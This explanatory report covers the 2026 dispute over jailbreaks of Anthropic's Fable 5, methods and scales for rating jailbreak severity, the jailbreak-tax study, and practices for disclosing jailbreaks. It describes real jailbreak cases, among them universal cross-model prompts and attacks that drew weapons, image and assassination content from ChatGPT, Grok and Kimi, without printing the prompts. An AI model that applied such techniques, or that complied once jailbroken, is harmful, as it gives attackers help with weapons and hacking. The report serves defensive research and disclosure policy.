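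The government may have had better evidence than it made public. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was CAISI's role. A US official also told Axios that the government had run its own tests once it was clear the issue needed attention. Neither gave results or said whether the tests came before the order.

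Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's opinion, and it seems to conflict with the official's account that CAISI had found the company's first changes inadequate. If CAISI did think the original safeguards were that strong, it is hard to see what justified keeping Fable offline for more than two weeks.

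The terms for ending the controls suggest that trust mattered as well as the technical fix. In his June 30 letter, Lutnick cited Anthropic's commitments to detect and report security risks and to work with the government on releases, according to Cyber Security News (2026). Two weeks earlier, a source familiar with the administration's thinking had told Axios that if Anthropic couldn't make its models impossible to jailbreak, the solution might simply be a change of attitude.

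Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants this done under a transparent process set out in law. Its main objection was that no company could release a model if a single narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall it. This is hard to dispute as a description of the technology, since UK AISI has broken the safeguards of every model it has tested.

An administration official responded that the government did not regard other companies' models as national security threats because none surpassed the bar that Mythos had set. By that standard, the seriousness of a jailbreak depends on how much of Mythos's extra ability it releases, and nothing made public about Amazon's report shows that the jailbreak released any. The public evidence therefore supports an urgent investigation and perhaps a brief pause for Fable, but not the withdrawal of both models.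 During the dispute, the two sides had no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic proposed a scale on the day the controls ended.

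## Judging how serious a jailbreak is

To judge how serious a jailbreak is, an assessor needs to establish what it lets an attacker do that they couldn't do before. This requires reproducing the result, checking that the output is correct and useful, comparing it with what other tools already provide, testing how far the technique extends, and finding out who could obtain it. A severity scale turns these findings into a rating, so the rating is only as reliable as the testing.

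### Reproducing the result

The assessor needs the exact prompts, the complete answers, and the date of the attempt, because the provider may have changed the classifiers since. One failed attempt is weak evidence that a jailbreak doesn't work, because a model can respond differently to the same prompt each time. If a jailbreak works on average once in 20 attempts, someone who tries it ten times has about a 60% chance of never seeing it work.

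The assessor should also make the request without the jailbreak. If the model still answers, there may have been no safeguard to get past. With Fable 5, the assessor should also check that Opus 4.8 didn't answer in its place.

The think tank CNAS recommends that government testers reproduce variants of an attack as well as the original. A small change in wording may make an unreliable jailbreak reliable, and an attacker would try such changes.

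### Checking that the output is correct and useful

A jailbroken model can still give wrong answers, so an assessor has to check them. The assessor can test an exploit by running it against a copy of the vulnerable software on an isolated machine. Nobody can safely test instructions for a biological weapon by following them, so the assessor must rely on expert judgment or on how well the model answers harmless questions that require similar knowledge.

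A jailbreak is also less serious when its useful output is hard to pick out. If a technique produces 100 possible vulnerabilities and only five are real, an expert might find the five, but a novice probably couldn't. Anthropic would give the technique a lower score because the attacker still has to supply the judgment that the model was meant to replace.

Some jailbreaks make the model itself perform worse, an effect called the jailbreak tax. Earlier studies of weaker models found a tax of anywhere from almost nothing to more than 90%, depending on the attack. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured it at Anthropic for newer Claude models. They applied 28 jailbreaks, most of which came from experienced testers attacking safeguards in real use, to five sets of multiple-choice biology questions that were harmless stand-ins for dangerous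 ones. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would.

The loss is the drop in accuracy under a jailbreak, as a share of the model's normal accuracy. For example, Haiku 4.5 normally scored 64.6% on a graduate-level science test and averaged 39.1% when jailbroken. It lost 25.5 percentage points, or 39% of its normal score. Averaged over all five tests, the loss was 33.1% for Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking effort.

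| Test | Haiku 4.5: normal and jailbroken accuracy | Loss | Opus 4.6, maximum thinking: normal and jailbroken accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science | 64.6%, 39.1% | 39% | 92.4%, 87.3% | 6% |
| Biosecurity knowledge | 82.2%, 55.1% | 33% | 89.9%, 87.8% | 2% |
| Virology | 47.9%, 32.7% | 32% | 71.9%, 67.4% | 6% |
| Laboratory protocols | 53.7%, 37.5% | 30% | 66.7%, 66.7% | 0% |
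| Gene cloning | 57.6%, 39.7% | 31% | 97.0%, 73.2% | 25% |

Most of Opus 4.6's loss came from the gene-cloning test. Its average loss on the other four was about 3.5%. Stronger models lose less partly because many jailbreaks disguise the request, and a weak model often fails to work out what the question is.

Performance seems to drop more on tasks that need reasoning than on tasks that need recall. Across all models, the average loss was 21.8% on the science test, which demands the most reasoning, and 12.0% on biosecurity knowledge, which demands the least. The pattern rests on only five tests, which also differ in other ways, and Zhu and colleagues call it suggestive.

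They also tried nine of the jailbreaks on longer research tasks, in which a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training used tools over many steps. The average loss was 40%, though it was only 1.7% for one jailbreak and 75.6% for another. This result is preliminary because the researchers had to adapt jailbreaks designed for single questions, and an attacker who spent more time adapting them might lose less. But the model often dropped the disguise partway through, so a monitor would probably have caught many of these runs.

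### Why a safety case should not count on the loss

A safety case is a developer's structured argument that a model is safe enough to release. Zhu and colleagues advise that a safety case should not rely on the claim that even a successful jailbreak leaves the attacker with a much weaker model.

An average over 28 jailbreaks is a poor guide to how much model performance an attacker would lose, because an attacker can choose the best one. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that UK AISI developed in February 2026, reduced the score of Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking effort by 2%. In a separate test with 25 harmful biology requests, it got 92% to 100% of them past Anthropic's classifier, depending on the model. The answers did not get worse as the attack got better at evading the classifier.

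Attackers also gain when the model improves, even if jailbreaking reduces its performance by as much as before. A jailbroken Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking effort did better on all five tests than Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak. An attacker who loses a quarter of a very capable model's ability may still get more help than last year's model could give at full ability.

The study covers only Claude models, and most of the 28 jailbreaks don't get past Anthropic's current classifiers. But OpenAI found a similar result on hacking tasks, where its best jailbreak lowered GPT-5.6's score by less than one percentage point. Anthropic's earlier finding that two evasion methods sharply reduced Claude Opus 4's science score may therefore be weak evidence about stronger models. To claim that a jailbreak weakens a model, a developer has to measure the loss for that model, jailbreak and task.

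### Comparing it with what attackers already have

If the output is good, the assessor gives the same task to weaker models and to ordinary security tools, such as scanners, which look for known flaws, and fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until it fails. For a fair comparison, each model and tool should get the same number of attempts and the same amount of human help.

The task also has to be hard enough to show differences between the tools. The task in Anthropic's retest of Amazon's finding was too easy to do this, because every model completed it.

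How serious a jailbreak is depends on how much effort it saves an attacker, as well as on whether it works. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic treats a technique as severe if it goes beyond what is widely available or substantially reduces the expertise, time or resources an attacker needs. A jailbroken model that lets a novice write an exploit in an hour helps the novice a great deal, even if a specialist could already write the same exploit in a month.

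### Testing its reach and who could obtain it

The assessor then tries the technique on other targets, other kinds of flaw and longer tasks. If the technique works on all of these, an attacker can use it against many victims, and it is more likely to cover every step of an attack.

Finally, the assessor asks who has the technique and who else could find it. A prompt posted on social media is available to anyone. A method that took specialists months to develop, and that only they and the model's developer know, is a much smaller immediate danger. That danger can grow quickly if someone publishes the method or another team finds it.

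### Anthropic's severity scale

Anthropic outlined a way to score the severity of a jailbreak on June 30, 2026, and published a fuller draft in early July. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale (CJS) covers only hacking. The assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds the scores to get a level. The levels are 0 (informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) and 4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each to be several times more serious than the one below.

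| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools can do the same | The output is at expert level or greatly speeds up experts, and misuse would have severe consequences |
| Breadth of capability gain | How many distinct targets, tasks or attack types the technique works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many different offensive tasks |
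| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works with a single prompt, on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential | It is already public, or easy enough to find that it might as well be |

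Capability gain depends on whether the output would help someone who already knows how to hack, while ease of weaponization depends on how much someone needs to know about prompting language models. A jailbreak that takes days of careful prompting but produces an exploit few experts could write would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is level 0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Without this rule, a famous prompt that got a model to repeat textbook examples could score points on the other three axes even though it gave attackers nothing new. Mitchell describes two of Anthropic's examples from opposite ends of the scale. A harmless example of SQL injection, a common attack on databases, is level 0 because it appears in ordinary tutorials. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety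 behavior across many offensive tasks is level 4.

Adding scores can also understate a danger. A secret technique that works on one target and needs great skill would get few points, even if it exposed a critical flaw in software that half the world uses. Anthropic therefore treats the calculated level as a minimum. A reviewer can raise it if one output is especially dangerous, if nobody can fix the problem soon, or if the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with another unfixed one.

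This prevents a developer from arguing for a lower result after the calculation if the result is embarrassing, but the developer can still give low scores on the axes beforehand.

### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw that let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. The flaw was in Log4j, a free component that a huge number of Java programs use to record events. Security teams around the world rushed to fix it after it became public in December 2021.

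Anthropic imagines that someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to find the Log4Shell vulnerability. In the versions set in December 2021, no other tool or model can find it. The jailbreak gives an attacker a way into servers whose owners don't know they are vulnerable, so the capability gain is large and the severity level is higher.

The model finds the same flaw in every version, but in the present-day version, Log4Shell is well known and every scanner detects it. Because the jailbreak adds nothing to an attacker's capability, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is level 0.

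Log4Shell can still harm someone who never installed the fix, but the level here is 0 because blocking the jailbreak would not protect that person. The attacker could use a scanner instead.

### Other proposals and the November framework

CNAS proposed its own four axes on June 26, a few days before Anthropic's outline. Universality is whether the jailbreak works for one prompt, for many in a domain, or across several domains. Depth is whether it works in a single exchange, a longer conversation, or a long task the model carries out by itself. Unlocks is how dangerous the released content is, from mild or already available material up to assistance with severe harm that would otherwise be out of reach. Diffusion is how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique.

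The main thing CNAS's axes add to Anthropic's scale is depth. An assessor scoring depth would record directly that UK AISI could not reliably get a jailbroken Fable 5 to complete long tasks. An assessor using Anthropic's scale could reflect that limit only in the score for capability gain or ease of weaponization, where a reader might not notice it. CNAS's axes also apply to biology and other subjects, but CNAS does not offer a formula for combining the axes.

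In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework, a likely successor to Anthropic's draft. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the framework closely resembles the draft, though the outlet could not confirm that Anthropic had helped write it.

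| What the assessor judges | Anthropic | CNAS | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gains | Capability gain | Unlocks | Capability gain |
| How many tasks it works on | Breadth of capability gain | Universality | Capability scope |
| How long a task it can sustain | No separate axis | Depth | No separate axis |
| How easy it is to use | Ease of weaponization | No separate axis | Ease of deployment |
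| How easy it is to obtain | Discoverability | Diffusion | Ease of discovery |

The Forum scores each component from 0 to 3. A 3 for capability gain means the jailbroken model can carry out cyberattacks about as well as the same model without safeguards. A 3 for scope means the technique works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without being redesigned. A 3 for deployment means a novice can start an automated attack with little effort.

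As in Anthropic's draft, capability gain matters most, and the baseline for measuring it shifts as other tools improve. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a jailbreak that helps an attacker knock a website offline by flooding it with traffic. Criminals already sell this service, so the jailbreak adds little unless it produces a better attack than the attacker could already buy. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak with a score of 0 is not necessarily harmless and that developers should still handle it under their ordinary policies.

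Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum plans to test version 1.0 against different jailbreaks and is taking comments until December 21. It advises against relying on the framework until then. A developer rating a jailbreak in early December 2026 therefore has no settled standard to use.

Other schemes leave out the comparison with existing tools. According to its *Jailbreak Evaluation*, the bounty company 0DIN scores jailbreaks from 0 to 10 based on how many models and vendors the technique affects, how well it works across subjects, and how dangerous the outputs are. That is a sensible way to rank submissions for a reward. But the score would presumably be much the same for a model that finds Log4Shell today as it would have been in 2021, so it gives a government little help in deciding whether attackers have gained anything.

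### What a score leaves out

Anthropic compares its scale to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws in ordinary software from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* welcomes the idea but warns that security teams have often misused CVSS. A CVSS base score doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected machine is reachable from the internet. The newsletter cites research finding that teams who choose what to fix by severity score alone do no better than by choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since dropped score-based deadlines for federal agencies and adopted a method that considers more context.

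Jailbreak scores could have the same weakness. A technique that may produce an offensive answer from a customer-service chatbot could do serious damage through a model that controls a company's servers. The developer can rate the technique, but only the company that deploys the model knows what it can reach. Resilient Cyber expects that most companies won't do the extra work, because most never did it for CVSS.

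### The baseline keeps rising

Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools has an awkward consequence. Each new model gives attackers more, which makes the next jailbreak look less important.

The advantage a jailbreak gives attackers over public tools can shrink within months. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, a jailbreak that released all of its hacking ability would have been a large gain over any public tool. At the end of August, the weights of GLM-5.3, which nearly matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, became public. Judging by that benchmark, the same jailbreak would then have added almost nothing to what attackers could do with public tools, though the attacks would do just as much damage.

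Several jailbreaks can add up to a serious gain for attackers even if none looks serious alone. Suppose each of five successive models is 10% better at hacking than the best one before it, and someone jailbreaks each of them soon after release. Each jailbreak's rating reflects only a 10% gain over existing tools, but after the fifth, attackers have 61% more hacking ability than they started with.

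Two developers could also each dismiss a jailbreak of their own model by pointing out that the other's model gives the same help. A developer can even cite other models of its own. Anthropic used eight models to show that Fable 5's exploit demonstration was not unusual, and five of them were other Claude models.

The best reply is that a severity rating is for deciding how urgently to deal with one jailbreak, so the right comparison is with the tools available today. If attackers can get the same help from a model they have downloaded, an emergency fix to Fable 5 won't stop them and may block defenders who use it for legitimate work.

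A developer deciding whether to release a more capable model can use tests that stay the same from one model to the next, such as the Firefox exploit trials that Anthropic ran on both Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. A jailbroken model's gain over existing tools is the wrong comparison for this decision, because it shrinks when a competitor catches up. An assessor could record both that gain and what the jailbroken model managed to do in absolute terms, so that later readers can see the total change.

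A stricter definition of the baseline would also help. Open-weight models belong in it because nobody can withdraw them, but a hosted model that gives the same help only after a jailbreak arguably doesn't, since its provider could fix the problem the next day. Excluding such models would stop two companies from using each other's unfixed jailbreaks as an excuse.

The moving baseline is easier to justify for hacking than for other dangers. When a tool for finding software flaws becomes common, defenders can use it too and repair what they find, which is a large part of why Log4Shell matters less than it did. Biology has no comparable repair, and each additional source of instructions for making a dangerous virus might reach someone who had not found the others. Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum have so far limited their scales to cyber jailbreaks, and neither scale should be applied to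 biology without a different rule for capability gain.

### Who does the grading

A developer has an interest in a low rating because a high one could take its product off the market. Resilient Cyber argues that a scale owned by the companies it applies to will have the same credibility problem as a software vendor's scores for flaws in its own products. Moving the scale to the Frontier Model Forum spreads ownership across several companies but keeps it within the industry.

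The scales leave much to the grader's judgment. Whether the capability gain is zero can depend on which tools the grader chooses for comparison. On Anthropic's scale, discoverability can score 0 if a trusted reporter keeps the technique confidential, though others may have already found it. If one team found a jailbreak in only a few hours, another team probably could too.

Letting the developer grade first is practical because the developer can test the unsafeguarded model, search its records for other people using the technique, and start within hours. Published criteria also make a generous rating easier to challenge, because a critic can point to the axis that seems wrong.

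For serious cases, someone else should repeat the work. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce reported jailbreaks, test them on models from different companies and rate them. The newsletter Resilient Cyber would rather give the scale to a body such as OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used security guidance and is developing AIVSS, a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The founding members of AIVSS include the newsletter's author and people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, so this would reduce the companies' influence without removing it.

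Government graders have interests too, and the administration published no test results to support its claims about Amazon's finding. Any grader can make its result easier to trust without publishing the jailbreak. It can publish the score on each axis, the models used for comparison, and how many attempts and how much human help each model had.

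## Reporting a jailbreak and deciding who is told

Someone who finds a jailbreak has to decide whether to tell the developer, other developers whose models may be affected, a government body or the public. People who find flaws in ordinary software have a standard procedure for this decision, but only parts of it suit jailbreaks, and most AI developers have not adopted even those parts.

### Coordinated disclosure

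In coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a software flaw tells the maker first, then keeps it secret for a limited time, typically a few months, while the maker prepares a fix. The finder then publishes the flaw. The secrecy protects users while they have no defense, and the deadline gives the maker a reason to hurry.

If a flaw affects many companies' products, a coordinator can handle the disclosure. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of the Software Engineering Institute, has done this since 1988. It accepts reports, works with the affected companies on fixes, arranges the period of secrecy and publishes an advisory afterwards. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) points out that no single company can suppress a finding indefinitely under this arrangement.

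AI companies already accept reports of ordinary software flaws. In 2026, researchers at the startup Hacktron AI used a flaw in OpenAI's forum software to get into an employee's ChatGPT account and the company's private code repository. They submitted a proposed code change to prove they had access, left sensitive information alone, and reported the flaw through OpenAI's bug bounty. OpenAI fixed the flaw, according to Rai in *OpenAI tightens AI safety rules as Claude exposes flaws in its systems*.

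Jailbreaks are harder to handle this way, partly because one technique may work on several companies' models. Mindgard, which tests the security of AI systems, found a prompt that made ChatGPT produce graphic sexual and violent images. The same jailbreak worked on Grok, SpaceXAI's (formerly xAI's) model, according to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026). Reporting the jailbreak only to OpenAI would have left Grok's users exposed.

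The fix may also be incomplete. OpenAI added safeguards against the image prompt, but Mindgard said small changes to the wording still produced disturbing pictures. Software patches can be incomplete too, but a prompt has far more possible variations than most software flaws.

Publishing a jailbreak also helps users less than publishing a software flaw does. When a software flaw becomes public, users can install the fix or turn the product off. Users of a hosted model can't repair its safeguards, so publishing the exact prompt helps attackers much more than users. The prompt may still work after the developer replaces the model. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found in *Security Stress Test* that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

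### Telling the developer

The developer of a hosted model is usually the right one to tell first, because it can block the jailbreak and search its records for other people using it. The finder risks getting no answer, having the finding dismissed, or having to promise silence before reporting it.

Barton-Cooper, who manages research at the AI safety program MATS, and Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, compared the developers' reporting channels in August 2026. The terms below are from that comparison.

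| Developer and subject | Where a finder could report a jailbreak | Terms in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: hacking, Fable 5 only | An open program on HackerOne, a platform for reporting flaws | Anyone could submit without a confidentiality agreement. There was no payment. Finders could publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and could tell other affected developers. |
| Anthropic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | A bounty program | Anthropic had to accept the participant, who signed a confidentiality agreement. Participants could not disclose even fixed jailbreaks without consent. |
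| OpenAI: the same weapons | A bounty program | OpenAI had to accept the participant. The agreement covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications. |
| Google | Feedback and legal forms inside its products | Google left jailbreaks out of its vulnerability disclosure program. |
| SpaceXAI | A safety email address | SpaceXAI left problems with the model out of its bounty program. |
| Meta | No specific channel | Meta left jailbreaks out of its vulnerability disclosure rules. |

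Anthropic announced its open program in July, just after the government lifted its controls on Fable 5. The company also has staff watching its channels around the clock for jailbreak reports, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains why Anthropic is more open about hacking than about biological weapons, and the timing supports them. There is also a reason to be stricter about biology, where defenders have no equivalent of a software fix. That is a reason to keep the prompt and the answers secret, but it doesn't explain why a participant should need permission to tell another developer that its model has the same weakness.

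The open program pays nothing, which is a weakness. Anthropic had written earlier that without legitimate, well-paid channels for reporting, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market instead. Public credit gives professional researchers some reason to report a jailbreak, but it probably wouldn't persuade someone who is considering selling one.

### Why Google leaves jailbreaks out

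Google prefers that people report jailbreaks through the tools in its products because, it says, fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". This is partly right, since a developer with a disclosure program promises the finder a fix within a reasonable time, and no developer can promise to end jailbreaks.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after the developer has seen a few examples. The classifier Anthropic trained within weeks of Amazon's report is some evidence for this. A developer can therefore repair a particular weakness quickly even if the general problem lasts for years. The developer still needs to hear about problems that take years to fix.

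The reporting tools inside Google's products are poorly suited to reporting jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them and found that a user could mark an answer as unsafe but got no acknowledgment and could not track the report. A separate form for unlawful content carried a warning that submitting it did not guarantee any action. Both tools are designed for reporting a particular answer, and neither has a place to explain a method that works on hundreds of requests.

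Companies may also have a legal reason to avoid receiving detailed reports. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that written evidence that a developer knew of a danger could help someone suing it for negligence. AI companies worry about such lawsuits. OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill to limit liability for mass harm from frontier AI, though it later withdrew its support. None of this proves that any particular report went unanswered because a company feared liability, and outsiders couldn't tell if the safety team was simply overworked.

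### Confidentiality agreements

The case for keeping a jailbreak confidential is strongest before the developer fixes it. If the jailbreak gives real help with a chemical weapon, anyone who reads about it before then can use it, and the developer can't take the answers back. The danger continues after the first fix because attackers can try variations on the old prompt. Confidentiality also makes it easier for a developer to show testers information it wants to keep from attackers, such as its classifiers' verdicts.

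The bounty agreements go further than this requires. Anthropic's agreement covers jailbreaks the company has already fixed, and neither company's agreement has a clear exception for telling another developer whose model is affected. Participants can't tell the public how often the safeguards fail or how long repairs take. The company also grades submissions itself, using criteria that participants can't see, so participants can't easily challenge a low rating in public.

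Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign a confidentiality agreement to tell an organization what is wrong with it, especially when they may not be paid. Some people evidently won't sign one. When OpenAI announced a biology bounty for GPT-5.5, most of the comments on the forum Hacker News were critical. One person wrote that the subject interested them very much but that a confidentiality agreement was a lot to ask.

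A skilled finder who refuses to sign the agreement may have no formal way to report a biological jailbreak. Many publish on X instead, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. So an overly broad agreement can cause the uncontrolled publication it was supposed to prevent.

### Legal protection for testers

Testing a safeguard against weapons questions requires asking them, which developers' usage policies forbid. The provider may not be able to distinguish a tester from an attacker through its monitoring. A tester could lose their account or, in the worst case, face a lawsuit.

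Many software companies offer a safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith and follow the company's rules. It usually covers only the kinds of testing in the company's program. If the program leaves out jailbreaks, the promise may not protect people who look for them, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave say this uncertainty can deter people from reporting at all.

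In 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking law. But the policy doesn't stop a company from closing a researcher's account or suing, and it is unclear whether "security research" includes persuading a chatbot to describe a nerve agent.

A tester can reduce the risk by getting written permission first, using harmless stand-in questions where possible, and stopping once the result is clear. Hacktron's researchers stopped once they had proved they could reach OpenAI's code. Someone testing a jailbreak can similarly collect only enough answers to show how far it reaches, remove the dangerous details from any copy they share, and avoid passing the answers around.

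### Telling other developers: Barton-Cooper's case

Barton-Cooper came across a jailbreak in September 2025 during other safety research. A prompt in code that Barton-Cooper had planned to publish was easy to adapt for misuse. Getting it to work reliably on one model took two or three hours. After about three days, Barton-Cooper had confirmed that it worked on three of the four leading models at the time, without adjusting it for each.

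Barton-Cooper began telling the affected companies that month. In October, xAI received a report at the email address it gives for problems with its models. The report included screenshots of several harmful answers, among them redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply.

Barton-Cooper (2026), in *From safety research prompt to cross model universal*, later reported results from testing 23 models from seven companies with 179 requests about hacking and weapons, including explosives. The nine most vulnerable models fully answered 84% to 100% of the requests. An automated grader judged the answers, which doesn't establish that they were correct. A biologist at the nonprofit SecureBio reviewed some answers from Gemini and Grok and found technical mistakes and gaps, but also extensive, usable detail on especially dangerous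 subjects.

By then some companies had fixed the problem, and others had released new models without fixing it. Newer Claude models and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 gave no fully harmful answers to the jailbreak. Gemini 3.1 Pro, with its reasoning turned off, answered 26 of the 29 hacking requests.

Grok had been one of the easiest models to break in late 2025, but it now resisted the prompt much better. Barton-Cooper could not tell whether SpaceXAI had acted on the report or had improved its safeguards for other reasons. Leaving a report unanswered creates a practical problem, because a finder who doesn't know whether a fix exists can't judge when it is safe to publish.

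Telling several developers about a jailbreak gets the same weakness fixed in more models, but each recipient is another organization that could leak the method. The report also gives each company a working attack on its competitors' models. A finder can limit this by telling each developer only that the technique works on its own model, though that makes it harder for the companies to cooperate on a fix. Someone also has to find the right person at every company. Even Gleave, whose organization tests models for several developers, has needed personal contacts to get the right team's attention.

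### Telling a government

A public body such as CAISI or UK AISI has less commercial reason than the developer to dismiss a report. It can reproduce the attack, try it on other companies' models, and reach people who would not answer a stranger. Davies said the UK AISI team had worked with most of the leading developers.

A finder who tells officials risks losing control of what happens next. Officials may act before the developer has time to respond, as they did after Amazon's chief executive spoke to them in June. Detail may also be lost before the account reaches the developer, as in June, when officials gave Anthropic only verbal evidence, according to the company's statement that Willison quotes. A finder can avoid some of this by sending officials and the developer the same written report at the same time, with the supporting tests and a clear statement of what the jailbreak did not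 achieve.

Governments may also help decide what to publish. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic issued a joint statement about mathematical weaknesses their experts had found in some encryption while testing unreleased models. The companies had promptly told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and begun consulting officials on what to publish and when, according to ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI*. Meanwhile, the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to move to stronger encryption faster.

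These weaknesses raised the same difficulty as jailbreaks, since a full explanation could help attackers before anyone had finished the repair. Operators could act on the agency's advice without knowing how the attack worked. The comparison is limited because users of a hosted model cannot take an equivalent step.

### Telling the public: Mindgard and Moonshot

Publishing a jailbreak can get a response when reporting it privately does not. In July 2026 Mindgard bypassed the safeguards of two Moonshot models, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm, and got them to discuss biological weapons and assassinations. It notified Moonshot on July 27 and published its results 47 days later, on September 12, according to Adevărul's *Un model AI dezvoltat de o companie chineză a oferit cercetătorilor informații*, which draws on the BBC's reporting.

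Mindgard says Moonshot reacted only after the BBC asked it for comment. Moonshot said its models refuse such requests at a high rate. It also told the BBC that it welcomed outside testing, was carrying out an internal review and was talking to Mindgard.

Mindgard's image jailbreak had followed a similar course. According to the security company Malwarebytes, OpenAI had apparently not answered Mindgard's May report when the researchers published on June 22. OpenAI did answer the BBC. This suggests that a reporter's question can reach people whom a researcher's message hasn't, although two cases involving one firm don't show how developers usually behave.

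Mindgard withheld the essential details of the Kimi jailbreak, so its announcement put pressure on Moonshot without giving attackers the method. Without those details, however, readers could not judge how serious the problem was. Ghosh notes in *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations* that the researchers did not establish whether the information about weapons would work. Mindgard sells security testing and benefits from alarming results, which is another reason for someone else to check them.

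Kimi's weights are public, and people who run their own copies don't need Mindgard's prompt, so keeping it secret achieves little against them. Secrecy matters more for the service that Moonshot runs itself. Mindgard believed that a jailbroken K2.6 could let attackers run code on computers connected to the model and reach the internet from there, and Moonshot can block this on its own servers.

### Pliny the Liberator

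Pliny the Liberator, an anonymous and widely followed jailbreaker, has more often disclosed jailbreaks directly to the public. Less than 48 hours after Fable 5's launch, Pliny announced on X that its safeguards had been bypassed and described the general approach. According to Infobae's *Prometía mayor seguridad* (2026), which cites Time, Pliny began publishing techniques after several companies ignored private warnings. Pliny has also worked with OpenAI on its safeguards and runs an online community of more than 20,000 people who develop jailbreaks together.

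In July 2026, Pliny withheld a jailbreak that Pliny claimed was universal. This kept the method from Pliny's large audience, where someone would surely have tried it, but it also meant that outsiders couldn't check the claim. A finder in this position can ask a body such as UK AISI to reproduce the result and confirm it publicly. Otherwise the developer can dismiss the claim, and readers have no good way to tell who is right.

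Publishing a jailbreak technique makes it easier to discover, which raises its severity score on Anthropic's scale. This happens even when the finder publishes it to prove that the jailbreak is serious.

### Proposals for a shared system

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to narrow their confidentiality agreements first. Full prompts and harmful answers would stay secret, but finders could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a deadline. Finders could also tell governments and other affected developers.

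Developers would publish their grading criteria in enough detail for an expert to apply them, and ideally let people who report jailbreaks appeal their grades to an independent specialist. If a company overruled the specialist, its leaders would have to approve the decision and include it in published statistics. Reporting programs would run all year and cover every area of catastrophic risk, since some bounties now open for only a month or two and cover one kind of attack on one product.

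Barton-Cooper and Gleave also ask companies to share more jailbreak data with each other. The Frontier Model Forum has arranged a sharing agreement among its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A member that receives a report of a jailbreak affecting several members could pass it on to the others, so the finder wouldn't have to contact each company. Outsiders can't tell how often this happens, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to publish how much they use the agreement. The agreement doesn't help developers outside the Forum.

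For the longer term, they propose a clearinghouse, an independent organization that would take a single report from whoever found a jailbreak. It would check the finder's identity, grade the jailbreak with the help of outside experts, and notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After giving developers a limited time to fix the problem, it would help the finder publish and pay them a reward from developers' contributions. It would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were, and how long the fixes took.

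In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton, Harvard, Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports of AI flaws directly into CERT/CC's coordination process. Someone who finds a flaw but doesn't know whom to contact at each affected company could leave that to CERT/CC, which has coordinated reports of software flaws for decades. But the project is at an early stage, and it depends on developers choosing to respond.

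Gleave has an interest in the proposal, since FAR.AI does the kind of testing a clearinghouse would need. The proposal would still fix a problem in Barton-Cooper's case, where one person had to find contacts at several companies and decide alone what was safe to publish.

A clearinghouse would hold many working jailbreaks in one place, which would make it a valuable target for thieves. It would also have to decide who counts as an affected developer. If a jailbreak worked on both Claude and Kimi, notifying Kimi's developer, Moonshot, would help it protect its users, but would also give a Chinese company a working attack on an American model. The US government might object to that.

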